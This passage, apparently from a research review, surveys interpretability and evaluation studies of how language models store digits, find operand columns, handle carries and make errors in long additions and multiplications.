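The replacement at the 8 is the most revealing. The inserted vector comes from the end of 9999, and a probe can read the value 9999 from it. If Mistral took the operand from this value, the answer should have changed to 11233, but it rose by only one. Each of the other replacements also changed the answer by exactly the difference between the old and new digits times their place value.

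So for this sum, Mistral seems to take each digit from that digit's own position, without using the running value. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model recomputes the running value at every position instead of building on the previous one. If so, the running value could become less precise without harming the addition.

This example comes from one model that uses one token per digit, so it may not apply to models that put several digits in one token. In early layers, replacing the vector at the last digit had a larger effect than that digit's place value would explain, and Zhu and colleagues don't know why. The last position may contribute some information gathered from other positions at that stage.

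Feucht and colleagues traced when Llama 3.1 8B fetches the information it needs to answer questions that ask which weekday comes a given number of days after another. By layer 15, the number of days had reached the last position of the prompt. Replacing the whole vector there with one from another question made the model use the other question's number 81% of the time. Replacing the vector at the starting weekday's token worked only until layer 17, which suggests that attention copies the weekday to the last position at layer 18. The model then computes the answer at that position.

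Every number in those questions fits into one token. In a long sum, the model has to fetch digits from a different column for each token of the answer. The neuron groups for units, tens and hundreds in *Modular Arithmetic* don't show how it does this, because that analysis left out the attention heads.

### How much of the answer is ready at the equals sign

A long answer also spans several tokens, and a model doesn't need all of its digits at once. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues probed three pretrained models at the end of prompts such as "147 + 255 =", before the models wrote the first token of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which writes 402 as one token, linear probes could read all three digits with high accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes read the first digit well and the second less well, and their accuracy for the last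 digit was below 24% at every layer.

These models differ in many ways besides their tokenizers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) isolated the effect of tokenization by training small transformers from scratch only on three-digit additions. They varied the tokenization of the operands and of the answer independently. One model received the operand 347 as a single token but wrote the answer 578 as three.

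In the main experiment, the models wrote numbers backwards, starting with the units, so no digit depended on a carry from a digit not yet written. When the answer was a single token, linear probes at the equals sign could read all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was harder to read when the operands were also single tokens. When the answer was three tokens, the probes could read only the units digit, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. The tokenization of the operands made little difference.

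Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model at each position only for predicting the next token correctly, so the model has no direct incentive to compute later ones. The missing digits don't indicate imprecision, because the models that wrote digit by digit got 98.6% to 100% of the sums right. They must have computed the tens and hundreds when they came to write them.

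When the models wrote the hundreds first, later digits mattered because they can produce carries. The table gives the accuracy of last-layer linear probes at the equals sign for models that wrote the answer digit by digit.

| Operands | Order of writing | Second digit written | Third digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | Units first | 11% | 10% |
| One token per digit | Hundreds first | 29% | 13% |
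| One token per number | Units first | 12% | 18% |
| One token per number | Hundreds first | 69% | 56% |

Chance is about 10%. So the models encoded more information about the later digits when carries depended on them, even though training didn't directly reward this. They encoded more about the tens than the units. This seems reasonable, because the units affect the hundreds only if the tens add up to exactly 9 before any carry.

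But the tokenization of the operands also matters, which complicates the claim that the answer's tokenization determines what a model represents. When an operand is a single token, attention that fetches its hundreds digit will probably fetch the tens and units too. If each digit has its own token, the model has to fetch them separately and may fetch only the ones it has learned to use. The probes may also compute part of the sum if the operands' digits are present in the activations.

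The models in this study had four layers and were not trained on ordinary text. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the same training incentive exists at any scale, and the results of probing Llama, Mistral and Gemma are consistent with this. The strength of the effect in large models is still unknown.

### Finding the right token

These probing and patching tests on multi-token numbers all used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The test on numbers of up to six tokens used only a one-billion-parameter model, and the digit-by-digit patching used only Mistral 7B. The evidence for the leading commercial systems comes from their outputs. The simplest test is copying, because a model that reproduces a long number exactly must be able to recover every digit.

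Even small models rarely make mistakes when copying single numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined answers to word problems whose numbers had been made much larger. At the highest level, only seven of 900 responses, 100 from each of nine models, contained a miscopied number, and four of those seven came from Qwen 2.5 7B. The models wrote out their working, but they still had to retrieve each number from the question to copy it.

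Long lists are much harder to copy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) asked models to copy lists of numbers into a program. On average, the output contained 63% of the numbers when the list had 100, 16% when it had 300 and 7% when it had 500. These figures are probably weak evidence of how precisely models represent individual digits. With 500 numbers, several models left out every number in more than half of their runs, which looks more like abandoning the task than misreading digits.

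In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly. On strings with long runs of the same letter, they often stopped too early or went on too long. The test used letters rather than digits, but the contrast shows that length alone doesn't prevent a model from copying tokens exactly.

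Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. A model can copy by position, using the 40th token of the original as the 40th token of the copy. Or it can copy by context, finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original and copying the token that follows. Copying by context fails when the same sequence occurs more than once.

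Experiments suggest that models combine copying by position with matching local context. Each test string repeated a short block of symbols until it was 1,000 symbols long, and then some of the symbols were changed at random. Leading models copied a string less accurately when it kept more exact repetitions. In a small transformer trained to copy, some attention heads focused on the markers around the original, as copying by position requires, while others matched local context. The head that made the final choice sometimes attended to wrong tokens near the right one.

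Matching context works well for most long numbers. In a random twenty-digit number, the chance that any three-digit sequence occurs twice is only about 14%, so a model could usually copy the number by finding the last three digits it wrote in the original and writing the digit that follows them.

This method is of little use in addition, because the digits of the answer generally don't match those of either operand. The model has to find the next pair of digits by position. Suppose it adds two eight-digit numbers and gets an eight-digit answer, with one token per digit and no spaces. Before it writes each digit, the operand digits in the same column are 8 and 17 tokens before the last token it processed. For twenty-digit numbers, the distances are 20 and 41. If a final carry gives the answer an extra digit, both distances grow by one for every digit after the first. Success at copying random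 strings is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the right column in a long sum.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy binary strings by position, up to a length that depends on the size of its weights. A one-layer transformer with standard position encodings fails on at least one string of five or fewer symbols, because the distance back to the right token changes with the length of the string. Large models have far more than two layers, so their difficulty with copying probably comes from what they learn in training.

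Models also have to represent position precisely. Guo and colleagues gave small transformers circles with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the models used the angles on these circles to encode each token's distance from a marker. After training on strings of up to 2,000 symbols, the models copied strings of up to 5,000 symbols with 98% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on how repetitive the strings were. The combined pattern of the four circles repeats after 5,005 positions, and accuracy on random strings collapsed just past that length.

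A model that represents digit positions imprecisely can get a calculation wrong even if it stores every digit exactly. If an attention head attends to the token next to its target, it retrieves a digit from the wrong column. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that frontier models misalign operands in long additions, and such attention errors might be the cause.

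## Noise in the carry during addition

A model that stores every digit exactly and finds the right columns can still get a sum wrong by mishandling a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (ICML 2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down to a whole number. In this account, a small error in the estimate usually disappears in the rounding, but near a whole number it can change the carry and make a digit wrong by one.

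### Raw sums and carry potential

The raw sum of a column is the total of its digits before any carry comes in. In 123 + 392 + 136, the raw sums are 5 for the hundreds, 14 for the tens and 11 for the units. A column's carry potential, Φ, is the value of all the columns to its right, measured in units of the column itself:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. At the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The whole part is the carry, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which agrees with the correct answer, 651. Adding the parts of the operands to the right of the column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100 gives the same potential.

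The fractional part of the potential shows how close the lower columns came to producing a different carry. At a potential of 1.51, their total would have to rise by 49 to make the carry 2 or fall by 52 to make it 0. Most of the potential comes from the nearest column. With three operands, a column's raw sum is at most 27, so the nearest column contributes up to 2.7, the next up to 0.27, and the third up to 0.027.

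### From noise to a wrong digit

Suppose the model's estimate of the potential is Φ + ε, where the error ε follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write δ for the fractional part of Φ. Rounding down gives too small a carry if ε is below −δ, and too large a carry if ε is at least 1 − δ. The chance of a wrong carry is therefore

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. For a potential of 0.99 and σ = 0.05, the first term is practically zero, and the second is Q(0.01/0.05) = Q(0.2), or about 42%.

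| Carry potential | Chance of a wrong carry at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost nil |
| 0.90 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 42% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.10 | 2% |
| 1.51 | almost nil |

As in the size codes, this noise is not truly random. The percentages are the share of sums with a given potential that are predicted to be wrong. The formula also fails near zero, where it predicts carries of −1.

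In a long sum of random numbers, the fractional part is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the formula over that range gives an error rate of about 0.8σ, so noise of σ = 0.05 would make about 4% of the columns wrong.

### Runs of nines

Addition requires the most precision when several columns in a row add up to 9. For example, 2,583 + 4,416 = 6,999, while 2,583 + 4,417 = 7,000. Increasing the second operand by one changes the first digit of the answer from 6 to 7. At the thousands column, the potential is 0.999 in the first sum and 1.000 in the second. Noise of 0.05 is fifty times that difference, so the model would be wrong about half the time in both cases.

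Each additional nine makes the gap ten times smaller. The formula places the threshold at the whole number, so a potential of exactly 1.000 fails half the time, however small the noise is. A threshold halfway between the two values, at 0.9995, would work better, but getting each of these sums right 99% of the time would still require noise of about 0.0002, more than 200 times smaller than 0.05.

This is the same problem as reading every digit of a number from its size. A method that works with separate digits avoids this problem because it can skip the columns that add up to 9 and check whether the first column after them produces a carry. This takes several steps, but it doesn't require fine resolution.

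Long runs of nines are rare in random sums. The potential falls within 0.001 of a whole number in about 0.2% of columns, and at σ = 0.05 these columns would account for about 2.5% of the errors. Most errors would come from potentials farther from a whole number, such as 0.96 or 1.03.

### Errors in ten-digit sums

The researchers tested this account mainly on Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers that uses one token per digit. They gave it 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and told it to output only a number. They also started the model's reply with the addition problem and an equals sign, so that it had to answer without writing out any steps.

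The analysis of each answer stops at the first wrong digit, because one mistake can lead to others. In one example with twelve-digit operands, the correct answer is 1315288899060, but the model wrote 1315289000060. The first error is in the seventh digit, which should be 8 but is 9. The potential at that column is about 0.899, so the carry should be 0, but the model answered as if it were 1. It then wrote 000 in place of 899, which is consistent with the mistaken carry. The noise formula predicts an error only about 2% of the time at this potential, so the example is not typical.

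Across the dataset, errors were most frequent where the potential was close to 1 or 2 and least frequent around 1.5. The formula fitted this pattern with an R² of 0.80 and a noise level of about 0.05. The fit included only digits that were off by one and left out ranges of the potential with few examples. At the fifth digit of the answer, which the researchers studied most closely, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed similar peaks, with an R² of about 0.7. The fitted noise was 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers.

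The arrangement of the model's last-layer activations fits this account. They form ten groups, one for each digit the model is about to write, and within each group they separate by carry. Activations with the same raw sum lie along a path that passes through several groups. If the raw sum is 1, for instance, the path runs from the digit 1 (with a carry of 0) to 2 (carry 1) and 3 (carry 2). An activation's position along the path follows the potential, and the activations for wrong answers lie mostly between groups. The researchers found these paths in two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space gave much the same order.

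The groups for 9 and 0 are far apart, so the ten groups do not form a circle. The researchers suggest that this prevents the model from slipping between 9 and 0. But noise in the carry alone should make such slips as common as any others. A column with a raw sum of 9 and a potential of 0.99 should come out as 0 instead of 9 about 42% of the time. If these slips are rarer, some of the noise must arise after the model has combined the carry with the raw sum.

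### Pushing the carry up and down

To test whether position along a path affects the output, the researchers changed the last-layer activations at the fifth digit. For the path of raw sums ending in 3, they took the direction from the average activation for correct 4s (carry 1) to the average for correct 5s (carry 2). They then measured how far they had to push four examples along this direction before the output switched between 4 and 5.

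| Example | Carry potential | Push needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |
| Wrong 5, should be 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| Wrong 4, should be 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The examples near 2 needed smaller pushes, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence, partly because there were only four examples on a single path. Also, at the last layer, pushing an activation along a direction that leads from 4s to 5s will favour 5 over 4 whatever the direction represents. Any activation that gives the two digits similar scores will therefore switch easily, whether or not an imprecise carry made them similar.

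Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, call patching at the last layer a "sanity check rather than evidence", because the activation there already determines the answer. They ran a more informative test on a six-layer transformer they had trained to multiply four-digit numbers. They paired problems that had the same or nearly the same raw sum in a column, but where one had a carry of 5 and the other a carry of 10. They then copied one activation from the problem with a carry of 5 into the other. If the model uses the carry stored in that activation, its output digit should change to the one implied by a carry of 5.

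In one middle column, this happened in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Even after the fifth, the last layer could still have drawn on other positions. This is good evidence that the activation supplies the carry, or possibly the raw sum with the carry added. The test can't distinguish the two. The carry was arranged around a ring, though, and in some other columns it first appeared at a neighbouring position.

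A similar test on Qwen3-4B would be most useful between layers 24 and 30. Probes can suddenly read the raw sum and the correct digit at layer 24, but the model's output step can't extract the digit until about layer 30. Attention is a plausible source of the noise because information about the carry rises most sharply in the outputs of the attention blocks, but the researchers did not trace it to any component.

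### Supplying the true carry

*The Shape of Addition* also describes an attempt to correct the model's answers. One probe read the last digit of the raw sum from the last-layer activation, and another read the carry potential. If the model's digit didn't match the digit implied by these readings, the procedure replaced it with the implied digit. To find out which reading caused more errors, the researchers then replaced each reading in turn with its true value.

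| Information used | Digit accuracy | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 86.3% | – | – |
| Both probes | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| True carry, probed raw sum | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True raw sum, probed carry | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true raw sum raised it only to 90.5%. The researchers conclude that the noisy carry potential is the main cause of the model's errors.

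The last two columns of the table weaken that conclusion. On the digits the model got wrong, the true raw sum helped almost as much as the true carry. Most of the difference in overall accuracy arose because using the probed carry introduced errors in about 5% of the digits the model got right. In those cases the model must have handled the carry better than the probe did, so much of the imprecision comes from the probe. Accuracy also depended on the type of probe. At the fifth digit, a probe trained to classify the carry as 0, 1 or 2 was right 96.8% of the time, while rounding down a probed potential gave the right carry only 92.1% of the time.

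The theory also doesn't easily explain why the true raw sum helped so much, because it assumes that the model usually gets the raw sum right and errs in the carry. One possible explanation is that the wrong digit dominates the last-layer activation and causes errors in the raw-sum probe.

The procedure worked better when the researchers allowed for noise with a margin of 0.1 around the probed potential. It then overrode the model less often and reached 89.6%. This suggests that the activations hold some correct information that the model does not use.

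### Noise or limited lookahead

Errors could also peak near whole numbers because a model doesn't use more distant columns. Baeumel and colleagues propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models use only the next column to predict a carry, and guess when that column doesn't determine it. With three operands, the next column leaves the carry undetermined when its raw sum is 8, 9, 18 or 19. The potential is then between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2, so these errors would also cluster around whole numbers.

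A variant of this idea closely matches the noise formula. Suppose a model uses the exact value of the next column and an average value for everything beyond it. With three operands, the variation this leaves out has a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the fitted noise. If neighbouring raw sums are about equally common, this variant and the noise formula predict nearly the same error rates.

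| Distance from a whole number | Noise of 0.05 | Next column only, average for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 42% | 41% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 13% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0% |

The peaks therefore can't show whether the model adds up all the columns imprecisely or leaves some of them out.

Results on shorter sums count against a strict one-column lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues had Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B add pairs of three-digit numbers whose tens digits add up to 9, so that the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. When they did, Mistral got the first digit right in 77% of problems and Gemma in 81%. When they didn't, the figures were 71% and 86%. A model that had no information about the units and assumed a carry 77% of the time would be right in only 23% of the problems without one. Both models must therefore have used the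 units to some extent.

For random units digits, the formula with noise of 0.05 predicts about 69% accuracy with a carry and 76% without. These figures are fairly close to the results, although the noise level comes from a different model and task. Researchers could separate the two accounts in long sums by keeping the next column fixed and varying the digits beyond it. Under a strict lookahead, the error rate would depend only on whether there is a carry, while under noise it would change gradually with the potential.

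### More operands and longer numbers

The researchers measured how the noise changes with the number of operands, using ten-digit numbers throughout.

| Operands | Fitted noise | Average error rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |

At a noise level of 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even for a potential halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely.

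This increase is much steeper than simple explanations predict. If each operand added an equal amount of independent noise, the total would grow with the square root of the number of operands, from 0.05 to only about 0.06 with five. Ignoring all but the next column would produce the same slow growth. The researchers suggest that attention becomes diluted when it has to gather more operands, but they did not test this. The rise in errors is also not specific evidence for noise, because a model that looked ahead one column and then guessed would make more errors with more operands too. Baeumel and colleagues estimate that this strategy would lower accuracy on the first digit from 93% with three operands to 83% with five.

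*The Shape of Addition* also states that noise rises with the length of the numbers, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The researchers varied the number of operands while holding the length fixed, but reported no comparable tests in which they varied the length. Qwen3-8B had a noise level of 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, the same as Qwen3-4B on ten-digit ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the larger model is more precise, assuming that the smaller one would do worse with twelve digits, but it could also mean that length has little effect.

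There is some reason to expect length to have a small effect, because each column contributes about a tenth as much to the potential as the column to its left, so the extra columns in a longer number hardly change it. Length could still increase the noise indirectly, for example by making it harder for attention to find the correct columns.

Longer sums would go wrong more often even if the noise stayed the same, just as exact recovery falls with length. If each column has an independent 4% chance of error, a model gets every digit right in 66% of 10-column sums but only 20% of 40-column sums. *AI-rithmetic* reports that frontier models' carry errors, which cluster where the next column adds up to 9 or 10, seem to occur roughly independently across columns.

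### Errors the formula misses

The fitted noise is too small to account for how often Qwen3-4B fails. The model got only 28% of the three-operand sums entirely right. With an error rate of 4% per column and answers of at most 11 digits, at least 56% should have been right, even if every error fell in a different sum. If errors are independent, about 11% of digits must be wrong to produce the 28% success rate. The formula may therefore show where errors are most common but underestimate how many there are. Guessing whenever the next column does not determine the carry would make about 10% of columns wrong, which is closer to 11%, but the results from Mistral and Gemma suggest that models do better than guess.

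Some errors probably don't come from the carry. At the fifth digit, 48 of the 705 errors were off by more than one. The researchers also separated out errors where their probe could not recover the correct raw sum. These errors were scattered widely among the digit groups instead of lying between neighbouring ones, so the model may have added the column's own digits incorrectly.

The first and last digits also follow different patterns. No carry enters the units column, so a noisy carry can't explain errors there, and there is less doubt about which carry is possible at the first digit. The researchers therefore apply the theory mainly to the columns in between. The formula also doesn't transfer readily to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that it fitted errors in two-digit products worse than a flat line did.

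Transformers can be more precise than this. *The Shape of Addition* also examined small models from *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) that were trained only on addition. A partly trained model had the same error peaks near whole numbers, and its activations formed continuous paths between digits. In a fully trained model, the activations formed more isolated groups, which suggests that further training can make a graded carry more discrete.

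## Which digits go wrong in long sums and products

When a language model gets a long product wrong, the first digits are usually right and most of the errors are in the middle. The last digits are easy for some models and hard for others. In long sums, by contrast, almost any digit can be wrong.

### The middle of a product

The clearest measurements come from *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), in which Deng, Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Spaces between the digits gave each one its own token, and the models wrote the product without intermediate steps. Both models got the first and last digits of new products right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. The drop was largest for the longest numbers, and increasing the training data from 6,480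 to 64,800 examples did not remove it.

To explain this U-shape, Deng and colleagues measured how well a few digits of the operands predict each digit of the answer when all the other operand digits are set to zero. The last digits of the two operands determine the last digit of the answer. For example, 27 × 38 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. The leading digits of the operands narrow down the first digit of the answer, but no small set of operand digits predicts the middle digits well. Deng and colleagues propose that models first learn the rules that need the fewest input digits.

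The leading digits alone don't quite explain an accuracy above 95%. In 93 × 47, another of the paper's examples, they give 90 × 40 = 3,600, but the product is 4,371, so the first digit would be wrong. A model that estimated the size of the whole product with a typical error of 1% would get the first digit wrong for only about 4% of random products.

### When the last digit is wrong too

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, found a different pattern in models not specially trained to multiply. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B two worked examples and then a new multiplication problem. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the probability the model assigned to the correct digit. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest operands, with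 ten problems for each size.

| Model and operands | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 2 × 2 digits | 81% | 52% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B, 5 × 5 digits | 87% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 2 13B, 2 × 2 digits | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B, 5 × 5 digits | 86% | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, 2 × 2 digits | 97% | 74% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B, 5 × 5 digits | 99% | 22% | 55% |

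As the numbers grew, the models could still predict the first digit easily but found the last digit very hard. Gambardella and colleagues think the models round the operands. In their main example, 592 × 392 = 232,064, rounding to 600 × 400 = 240,000 gives the right first digit. Both Llama models produced the final 4 in only about 20% of runs, even though it should be easier to get than the first digit, since it only requires multiplying 2 by 2.

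In that example, the models most often ended the number before writing a sixth digit. Some of the low scores for the last digit may therefore come from the models failing to track the answer's length. Switching off parts of the network probably also lowered the scores, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies Deng and colleagues reported.

Supplying the correct earlier digits helped a lot with the last digit, although its value doesn't depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's activations differ after a wrong digit, which makes further wrong digits more likely. Supplying the earlier digits also prevents earlier mistakes in the answer's length. On either explanation, errors at the end of an answer can result from earlier ones.

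The two studies' results for the last digit probably differ because their models were trained differently. The models in the first study were trained on thousands of products, whereas those in the second had only the arithmetic in their training text and two examples in the prompt. The rule for the last digit is easy to learn, but Llama 2 and Mistral had apparently not learned to apply it to long numbers.

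### Counting the work in each column

A model can have perfect copies of both operands and still find the middle of a product hard. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and each of these partial products belongs to a column. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation as

s_k = sum of all a_i · b_j with i + j = k

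c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10, rounded down

where a_0 and b_0 are the units digits of the operands, a_1 and b_1 the tens digits, and so on. The sum of the partial products in column k is s_k, the digit of the answer is c_k, and the carry into the next column is r_k. No carry enters the units column. The table works through 4738 × 2915 = 13,811,270.

| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
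|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5, 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 7×5, 3×1, 8×9 | 110 | 2 | 112 | 2 |
| Thousands | 4×5, 7×1, 3×9, 8×2 | 70 | 11 | 81 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 4×1, 7×9, 3×2 | 73 | 8 | 81 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×9, 7×2 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 |
| Millions | 4×2 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the columns hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 partial products from right to left. The thousands column has the most, and its total, including the carry, can reach 350. An error of one in that total makes the digit wrong. In a sum of two numbers, such as 4738 + 2915, each column holds only two digits, so its total is at most 19 including the carry, and it carries at most 1.

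This difference grows as the numbers get longer. When both operands have 20 digits, the fullest column of the product holds 20 partial products and its total can reach 1,790, while a column of the sum still holds two digits.

Few partial products contribute directly to the first digits of a product, but carries from every column below can change them. Gambardella and colleagues give an extreme example. The square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 starts with 9, while the square of the next integer starts with 1. Such cases are rare, and a good estimate of the product's size is usually enough to get the first digits right. A rough estimate is not enough for the middle digits, which require far more precision and depend on far more partial products than the last digits do.

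The number of partial products in each column would by itself produce a much shallower U than the one Deng and colleagues found. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) describes a simple model in which each single-digit operation fails independently with probability p, so N operations all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The last digit of a product depends on one partial product, so an accuracy of 95% there implies a p of 5%. In a five-digit by five-digit product, the fullest column has five partial products, which would all be right 77% of the time. Including the ten partial products in the lower columns, which affect the digit only through the carry, reduces this to 46% at worst. Mistakes in adding the partial products would reduce it further, but the observed accuracy of 10% suggests that the models weren't calculating the middle digits at all.

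Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit by four-digit products, written with the units first. The models learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. They never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit, and got fewer than 1% of products entirely right. A larger version, with 12 layers instead of 2, failed on the same digits.

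Different training can prevent such failures. A two-layer model of the same kind got every product right after training that started with written-out steps and gradually removed them. Bai and colleagues also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy on products of this size after fine-tuning.

Multiplication itself doesn't require handling many digits at once. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry, and argues that dependence on distant digits comes from the way the calculation is laid out. This is consistent with the column counts, which measure how much a model has to combine before it writes a digit when it answers directly and has nowhere to write down the steps.

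A model may also use a method other than the one taught in schools. Deng and colleagues tested this by training two models only on the partial products from four multiplication methods. Both models then became slightly to substantially worse at multiplying two-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the models don't calculate with partial products. The evidence is fairly weak, because narrow training can damage related skills. Each middle digit of the exact product depends on the same operand digits whatever method a model uses.

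### Products in small models from 2026

In a more recent study of errors in products, published in October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps.

Their figures for Qwen3.5-2B, a model with one token per digit, suggest that its errors were concentrated in the middle digits even without special training. When multiplying numbers of up to two digits, it got about 3,000 of 8,991 problems wrong, and 2,920 answers had a wrong tens digit, which is in the middle of a four-digit answer. When multiplying three-digit numbers, it got about 2,200 of 3,000 wrong, and 1,670 answers had a wrong hundreds digit, which is in the middle of a six-digit answer.

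The tens digit was wrong in 32% of the smaller problems but only about 8% of the larger ones. The number of partial products can't explain this difference, because the tens digit depends on at most two partial products and a carry, however long the operands are. At least for this model, being in the middle of the answer seems to make a digit harder for some reason beyond the number of partial products.

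The wrong digits were far from random. Of the wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the right digit (both odd or both even). Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so choosing a wrong digit at random would match parity 44% of the time. Wrong units digits matched parity in 89.8% of cases, but this is less informative because three quarters of the products were even and the model favoured even digits, which would by itself produce a match rate of about 79%.

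| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Llama and Gemma showed no parity effect. Llama puts up to three digits in one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that both models may have been too inaccurate to show it, since Gemma got fewer than 3% of the three-digit by three-digit products right. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger one but showed a weaker effect.

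Bolton and colleagues think that Qwen tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, and they connect this with periodic codes. The parity of the tens digit requires a circle with a longer period, such as 20, because a period-2 circle gives only the parity of the units digit. A model that read a period-20 circle correctly and a period-100 circle badly would miss by multiples of 20, much as other models miss sums by multiples of 10 or 100. This explanation is only a guess, since Bolton and colleagues did not examine activations. Feucht and colleagues found a period-20 circle for sums in Llama 3.1 8B, but the smaller Llama model does not show the parity effect in its products.

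Wrong digits in the higher columns of Qwen3.5-2B's answers were more often off by one. This was true of 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, compared with about 20% for random errors. Only the largest products reach these columns, so there were fewer errors to study. Bolton and colleagues attribute the off-by-one errors to carries, but a slightly inaccurate estimate of the product's size could also cause them, because these columns often hold the first or second digit of the answer.

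The model estimated size fairly well. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1% of the true value. A wrong tens digit in a four-digit product would often cause an error of about this size. For example, answering 2,520 instead of 2,500 is an error of 0.8%.

For nearly every operand size, the model was most accurate on products without carries, such as 40 × 22, and least accurate on those with more than two carries, such as 99 × 55. But the noisy-carry formula from addition fitted the errors in two-digit by two-digit products very badly, with an R² of −1.74. One reason may be that carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99 × 99, the carry into the hundreds column is 17, whereas in a sum of three numbers no carry is more than 2.

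### Borderline carries and misaligned operands in long sums

Every column of a sum takes the same amount of work, so the middle digits should not obviously be harder. The best evidence on long sums comes from *AI-rithmetic*, which a team at Google published in February 2026. The team asked several leading 2025 models to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

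GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Telling them to write only the answer doesn't necessarily prevent this, so the results may not show what these models can do in a single pass.

The researchers looked for borderline carries and misalignments. In a borderline carry, the first wrong digit is off by one and the next column adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. The model has either carried a 1 from a total of 9 or failed to carry a 1 from a total of 10. In a misalignment, at least the first six digits of the answer match the sum the model would get if it shifted one operand by up to ten places. A random answer would match this closely about 0.002% of the time.

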